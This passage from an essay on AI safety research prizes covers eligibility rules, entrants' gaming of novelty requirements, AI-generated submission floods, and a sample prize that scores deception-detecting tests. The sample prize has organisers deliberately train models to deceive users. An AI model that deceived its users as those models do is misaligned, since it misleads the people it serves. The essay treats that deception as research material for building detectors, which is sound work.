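The funder should give the list of topics and the counting rule to somebody outside the organisation before the draw. Otherwise, the funder will be tempted to decide later that a borderline paper belongs to a prize topic. The people who assign papers to topics should not know which topics had prizes.

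The entry form should take at most about twenty minutes. Gould and colleagues found that asking Ideas to Impact participants for much more reporting risked reducing participation, since they were working with no guarantee of payment. Judges should not see the answers about timing and alternatives, because entrants will be less candid if they think honesty could reduce their chances of winning. The form should also ask every entrant to agree to a later interview.

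Gould and colleagues recommend following up at least a year after the award, though they think even a year is probably too soon to judge long-term effects. At one year, the funder can see whether output fell after the deadline and whether rejected entrants continued their work. By three years, it can see whether newcomers are still working on AI safety, which may matter more than their submissions.

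The records will not agree exactly, and the funder can learn from the differences. Suppose the topic counts suggest 24 additional papers, but the dates show that no more than 15 entries were new. The remaining papers may have come from people who read the announcement but never entered, or the larger figure may be partly due to chance. The interviews and the survey of plans would help the funder decide which is more likely.

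Williams suggests asking whether a prize would look worthwhile under a range of reasonable counterfactuals. To judge this, a funder could write down before launch the most it would pay for an additional result, perhaps what a similar project costs through a grant. If grants produce additional papers for $40,000 each, the $600,000 programme has to add at least 15 papers of similar quality to do as well. With only twelve topics, the funder will probably have to decide whether to run the prize again before it can rule out that the prize had no effect.

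## Eligibility and payment rules that favour new work

A funder can also try to get more new work by changing who may enter and what the prize pays for. There is little evidence on how to do this. *Unlocking Smart Data* (2023), a literature review by Challenge Works and DeepSeer for the British government, found very few studies that showed what would have happened with a different prize design. The case for each of the nine rules below therefore rests mostly on how entrants would probably respond.

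### Rules about when the work began

A *cut-off date* excludes work that was public before the prize opened, which is the most obvious kind of relabelling. It does not exclude unpublished work that is nearly finished, as SafeBench's winners showed. A team that has already published can also reword its paper and change the title. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration that produced three differently worded manuscripts in about two hours each, none close enough to existing papers to trigger a warning from similarity checks. A strict cut-off date can also exclude improvements to published work. A team that had already published a test of one company's models might earn nothing for extending it to four companies' models.

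*Registering a plan before starting* would exclude both relabelling and retiming if everyone were honest, but a plan's date doesn't show whether the work had already started. A team with a finished test can write a plan to fit its results, register it, wait three months and submit. The rule would also exclude unplanned discoveries unless entrants could amend their plans, and the biomedical researchers interviewed earlier often changed direction mid-project.

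*Releasing new problems or data at launch* is much harder to get round. Entrants cannot submit old answers, but they can still use old techniques, as in Gray Swan's contest. This approach also excludes research that takes longer than the contest, and answers to questions the organisers did not think of.

### Rules about what the prize pays for

A funder can require *disclosure of earlier work* and pay only for the improvement:

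*payment = prize × (value of entry − value of earlier version) ÷ value of entry*

If the team's earlier test was worth 8 units a month and the extended one is worth 10, a $100,000 prize pays $20,000. The rule pays for improving old work but not for relabelling it. An entrant can get round this by declaring an old draft instead of the latest one. If the old draft was worth 4 units, the payment rises to $60,000. Judges' errors also matter more, because an error of one unit in each score could make an improvement of 2 look like anything from 0 to 4. The rule also doesn't catch retiming, since a team whose test was half built on opening day gets paid for the second half even if it would have finished anyway.

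One participant in the 2019 discussion of the AI Alignment Prize proposed splitting it into one prize to bring the field prestige and another to support people who lacked funding. The second would pay out as soon as an entry was good enough, minus any salaries, grants and other prizes the entrants had received for the work. A team with a $150,000 grant would get nothing from a $100,000 prize for the same work. The deduction would exclude much existing work that is relabelled or retimed for the prize, but only if somebody had paid for it. Alexander Turner, whose winning work was largely a spare-time project that he would probably have done anyway, would have kept most or all of his award under this rule.

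Entrants could get round the deduction by charging their hours to another project or by entering in the name of an unpaid co-author. The deduction could also discourage good new work. A strict organiser might deduct a doctoral student's stipend even though it pays for a thesis on another subject, while an amateur with large savings would lose nothing.

The Victorian agricultural society charged *an entry fee that it refunded if the work was new*. A fee of a few hundred dollars would discourage people with almost no chance of winning, but it would hardly deter a strong team that relabelled old work as new. In the earlier model, the team with a finished test expected to gain $28,000 by entering. If the team thought there was a 50% chance that the judges would call the test old, the fee would have to exceed $56,000 to deter the team from entering.

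When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants made fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026). Prize entrants could respond to entry fees in a similar way, by combining several old projects into one entry. Checking entries for novelty doesn't show whether the prize prompted the work, because a benchmark can be new to the field and still have been under way before the prize opened.

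### Rules that change who can win

The Alignment Research Center required proposals for its latent knowledge contest to answer all known objections. It warned that it might add counterexamples during the contest, which later entries would also have to answer. When it paid four people for existing proposals, it added the relevant counterexamples to its list, so nobody else could win by repeating those ideas.

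A rule that disqualifies entries open to a listed objection excludes relabelled versions of ideas that the field has already rejected, but not good work that its authors have kept private. An entrant can get round it with a narrow patch that avoids the listed objection without solving the underlying problem. The rule also excludes promising ideas with a known flaw that somebody else might have fixed. It makes new work riskier too, because a counterexample added just before the deadline can disqualify an entry that took weeks. An organiser could reduce this risk by closing the list a month before the deadline.

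*A separate track for newcomers* excludes established researchers, who do most of the relabelling, and organisers need no evidence about when anyone started. But an established group can enter under a new student's name, so the condition should apply to every contributor, including supervisors. The track also loses the best work by experienced people, who would need another way to win. Participants in the 2019 discussion suggested a flat prize that each person could win only once, and winners could then earn smaller sums by mentoring later winners. Another participant doubted that money would help much, because people able to mentor were already the field's scarcest resource.

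*Small first-stage awards that pay for time* exclude nobody. They let people who cannot work unpaid for months start new projects, which raises the share of entries that are wholly new. But they have the same problem as challenge grants, because a team that has already finished its project can write the most convincing plan. Limiting the awards to newcomers would help. Some people will take the money and produce nothing, and the final prizes will be smaller.

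None of these rules reliably stops displacement. A newcomer track comes closest, since its entrants mostly give up work outside AI safety. For other entrants, the funder has to rely on what they say about the projects they set aside.

### How strict rules can reduce good work

A cut-off date gives researchers a reason to hold back results. Someone who finishes a test in July and expects a yearly prize to open in January may lose eligibility by publishing the results before then. The funder can remove most of this incentive by accepting anything published since the previous round's deadline, or by letting researchers register work at any time and publish it immediately.

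People respond to announced opening dates. The curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data, stopped accepting reports of security flaws for all of July 2026. None arrived through the official channel that month, compared with more than one a day in May. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), expected a queue of saved-up reports when reporting reopened, with more duplicates than usual. Researchers waiting for a prize to open could similarly spend months repeating each other's unpublished work.

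Paying only for improvement gives entrants a reason to hide earlier drafts. Suppose winning is worth $50,000 in reputation, while an entrant caught hiding a draft loses the prize and suffers $50,000 of damage to their reputation. In the example above, an honest winner gets $70,000 in cash and reputation, while one who hides the draft gets $150,000 if nobody finds out. Hiding the draft is worth more on average if the chance of getting caught is below 40%. Guaranteeing every winner at least $40,000 would lower that threshold to 30%, but the funder would pay more for existing work. Even honest entrants may stop posting early code publicly, where other researchers could have used it.

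Rules that exclude existing work can also lead a team to drop a good project for a worse one. If a team is three months from finishing a valuable tool but can win only with something new, it may put the tool aside for a year to work on a new entry. Researchers also tend to do worse when they move away from their earlier work, so the new project may not make up for the delay.

### When to pay for existing work anyway

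Whether work is new is only a rough guide to whether it depended on the prize. Continuing a strong project may be worth more than starting another, especially if the strong project might otherwise run out of money.

Suppose a funder could spend $20,000 to finish a project that has a 90% chance of success, or $100,000 on a new project with a 40% chance. Either would be worth 300 units if it succeeded. The new project yields an average of 24 units per $20,000. Funding the existing project adds an average of 270 units if nobody else would pay to finish it, so it is the better choice as long as there is at least a 9% chance of that.

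This is a strong argument for grants to existing projects but a weaker one for prizes, because a prize usually pays far more than the remaining cost of the work. If the funder offered $100,000 for the same project instead of $20,000, the chance that it would otherwise stop would have to be about 40%, even allowing for the money saved if the project failed. The team would also need enough money to keep going until the award.

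A funder should still accept a prize that prompts few new entries if each one costs less than the alternatives. Suppose a $600,000 programme attracts 200 entries and only 10% of them exist because of it. Each additional entry costs $30,000, which is a good price if grants produce similar work for $40,000. A low share of new work also matters less if the funder mainly wants to identify talented people, or if winners have to release valuable code they would have kept private. Getting a test three months sooner can be worth the whole prize if a developer is about to release a dangerous model.

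Excluding the best existing work can also damage the prize. If everybody knows that the leading test of deception was ineligible, winning is weaker evidence of a test's quality, so it does less for newcomers' reputations too.

### AI-written entries so far

All nine rules take judges' time, and AI has made entries much easier to produce. Curl used to pay people who found security flaws, but in 2025 it received a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, added a form requiring people to declare any use of AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had used it. Banning them did not work well either, because they could open new accounts. Curl ended the payments at the start of 2026.

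The reports then became better and more numerous. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that almost every report now involved AI and that 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, about the same as before AI became common. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg received 18 on one day in May, as many as had arrived in two months two years earlier. Developers have to check every report, and for each real flaw they also have to judge its importance, fix it and explain it to the public. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes spending almost all day on this, so good entries can overwhelm judges as easily as bad ones.

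Many people kept reporting flaws after curl stopped paying, so they evidently didn't need the money to look for them. But AI tools improved over the same months, so the increase in reports doesn't show how much work the payments had prompted.

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its reward programme for open-source software because it was receiving a growing number of automated submissions, the vast majority of which were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

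Academic publishing has seen similar growth. Wang and colleagues cite a study which found that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, mostly because of manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text. They also cite an estimate that submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT and by 59% a year afterwards. Lawford (2026) reports in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that arXiv, the main website for unpublished papers in the field, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly double the number two years earlier. arXiv now limits each person to two submissions a month.

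Fully automated research is uneven in quality. One system produced 166 complete papers on AI. Wang and colleagues report that reviewers gave a sample of 140 an average score of 3.17 on a scale like ICLR's, and that only 11.4% averaged 6 or higher. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) describe a later experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study with code and data. In blind comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human papers on rigour but lower on novelty and significance. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they also flagged 10 of 16 corrected ones. Judges of a safety prize would therefore need to run an entry's code as well as read its text.

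### When entries cost less than judging

In the earlier model, a newcomer did not enter for a $100,000 prize because new work cost $60,000. If AI cut all costs by 90% and the chances of winning stayed the same, the newcomer would expect to gain $1,500 by entering, and the safety researchers starting from scratch would expect to gain $11,000. Cheaper research therefore raises the share of entries based on new work, as long as the judges can cope with them.

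Suppose entries keep arriving until the average winnings equal the cost of preparing one, all entries have the same chance, and nobody cares about reputation. Then

*total judging cost ÷ prize money = cost of judging one entry ÷ cost of preparing one entry*

| Cost of preparing an entry | Entries for a $1 million prize | Judging cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 25 | $25,000 |
| $4,000 | 250 | $250,000 |
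| $400 | 2,500 | $2.5 million |

When preparing an entry costs less than judging it, the funder spends more on judging than on prizes. The agricultural society had a milder version of this problem. By the mid-1850s it had more entrants than it could test, and Brunt and colleagues report that the cost of trials was a major reason it later held fewer competitions.

If the number of entries grows and the funder doesn't pay for more judging, mistakes will increase. Suppose 25 entries deserve a closer look, and a quick check passes 90% of these and 5% of the rest. With 250 entries in total, two thirds of those that pass deserve a closer look. With 2,500 entries, of which still only 25 are deserving, the share falls to about 15%. Relabelled work would then have a further advantage, because its authors have had longer to polish it. In Bichler and Gopal's model, committing to ignore presentation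 becomes more valuable as good presentation gets easier to produce.

AI can do some of the judging. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that a 2026 conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one AI review to supplement the human reviews. Some reviewers use AI without permission. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites a finding that AI had written 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. Bichler and Gopal point out that checks for errors catch flawed papers but let through valid papers of little importance. As AI makes fewer mistakes, more of the unwanted entries will be valid but unimportant, and somebody will have to decide which results matter.

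Organisers can also limit the number of entries with fees or caps. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced a $100 fee, used to support reviewers, for each paper submitted to a 2026 AI conference, but waived it if none of the paper's authors had another submission. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) also recommends fees, along with a first round of review that only removes unsound papers. But *Flow-by-Flow* argues that a fee won't deter someone who expects to earn more than the fee from each submission.

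A cap on submissions makes entrants choose which projects to enter. In Lawford's model, someone with nine projects spread evenly in quality between 0 and 1 submits work averaging 0.5 if they enter all nine, and 0.9 if they enter only the best. This depends on authors knowing which of their projects is best. They seem to be fairly good at this, since authors' rankings of their own papers at one AI conference predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Lawford also shows that fees can exclude some authors entirely, while a cap still lets everyone submit. For a prize, though, a cap works against new work when an entrant has to choose between a finished project and an uncertain one.

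When new work is cheap, a prize is also less likely to be the reason it gets done. If anyone can produce a useful test with $4,000 of computing, somebody probably will without a prize, and the funder could also buy the test directly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using AI agents to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. The agents proposed ideas and ran experiments at a total cost of about $18,000, according to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a summary of the study. A prize should therefore pay only for work better than the funder could get from such agents.

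### A sample rule set for $1 million

The rules below apply to a prize for tests that detect deception in AI models. The $1 million covers payments to entrants but not judging or evaluation.

| Rule | Terms |
|---|---|
| Fresh problem | The organisers train six models to deceive users in known ways. They release three on opening day and keep three for scoring. |
| AI baseline | Before opening, the organisers spend $20,000 on AI agents that try to build a test, and publish the best one. A winning entry has to beat it. |
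| Registration | Everyone proves their identity and may join only one entry. Teams register a plan and their latest draft or code, then may publish at any time. |
| Format | Teams submit a 1,500-word summary and code that the organisers can run. |
| Main prizes | The six best entries win up to $100,000 each, but only for improvement on their registered version. Money left over goes to the next-best entries. |
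| Newcomer prizes | Five teams in which nobody has published on AI safety win $30,000 each. |
| First-stage awards | Twenty-five newcomers receive $10,000 each after submitting a plan and discussing it with the organisers. |
| Shared methods | Entries that work in essentially the same way share one prize. |

The format follows Kostakos (2026), who proposed in *Ignore the Writing* that papers should consist of a 1,500-word brief and an appendix that machines can check, leaving humans to judge whether the work is worthwhile. The organisers run each test on the three hidden models and calculate

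*score = share of deceptive answers caught − share of honest answers wrongly flagged*

A program that labels every answer deceptive scores zero. If running a test costs $20, the organisers could score 2,500 entries for $50,000, then pay experts $60,000 to read the best 60. The main weakness is that deception the organisers train into a model may not resemble deception that arises by itself. They should at least train the hidden models with different methods from the first three, so that a test cannot win just by detecting the training method.

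The rules include no entry fee, because the cap and automatic scoring already limit the burden of weak entries. They also don't deduct salaries, which would be hard to do without penalising students and people who work on their entries at weekends.

If a laboratory team has a nearly finished paper, an ordinary prize for the best test would probably pay the team $100,000 for work it was about to publish anyway. Under the sample rules, the team registers its draft, publishes on schedule and spends $10,000 adapting the test to the new models. The registered version scores 0.40 and the final one 0.50, so the team wins a main prize and receives $20,000. The other $80,000 goes to entries further down the list. The prize pays for an improvement the team probably would not have made otherwise, and the best test still gets the recognition.

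But if the team was only halfway through when it registered, its draft might have scored 0.20. It would receive $60,000, mostly for progress it would have made anyway. It could get the same amount by registering an old draft. The organisers can check the dates of code and the team's grants, but they will miss some cases.

A doctoral student who works on image recognition would give up $25,000 in time and delayed thesis work to enter. The student has a 5% chance of a main prize worth $150,000 including reputation, so with no other prizes on offer they would expect to lose $17,500 and would stay out. Adding a 30% chance of a newcomer prize, worth $50,000 including reputation, reduces the expected loss to $2,500. The first-stage award turns that loss into an expected gain of $7,500, so the student enters. The entry is wholly new, and it displaces work on image recognition rather than other safety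 research. The organisers still need to ask whether the student was planning to move into AI safety anyway.

An outsider might spend $4,000 on AI agents that produce 40 tests over a weekend. If a prize had no cap on entries and experts read every one, judging all 40 would cost $40,000. Under these rules, the outsider has to try the tests on the three public models and submit the best one. If that test repeats what the organisers' own agents found for $20,000, it wins nothing. If the outsider gave the agents a better idea and the test beats the baseline, it deserves the full prize, however little of the work the outsider did.

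Prizes with automatic scoring suit this entrant well. In August 2026 Anthropic described agents that fix one alignment failure at a time, where a benchmark can show whether the fix worked. It distinguished this from research that is hard to supervise, where people can misjudge the work and miss an agent's errors. Organisers of a prize for theories of alignment could not score 40 entries by running them, so a cap on entries would matter much more.

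The outsider also qualifies for the newcomer track, which exists to bring people into the field. Before awarding a newcomer prize, the organisers should ask the outsider to explain where the test fails and what to try next. Someone who can't answer can still win a main prize if the test is useful, but the $30,000 would do more good going to the student.
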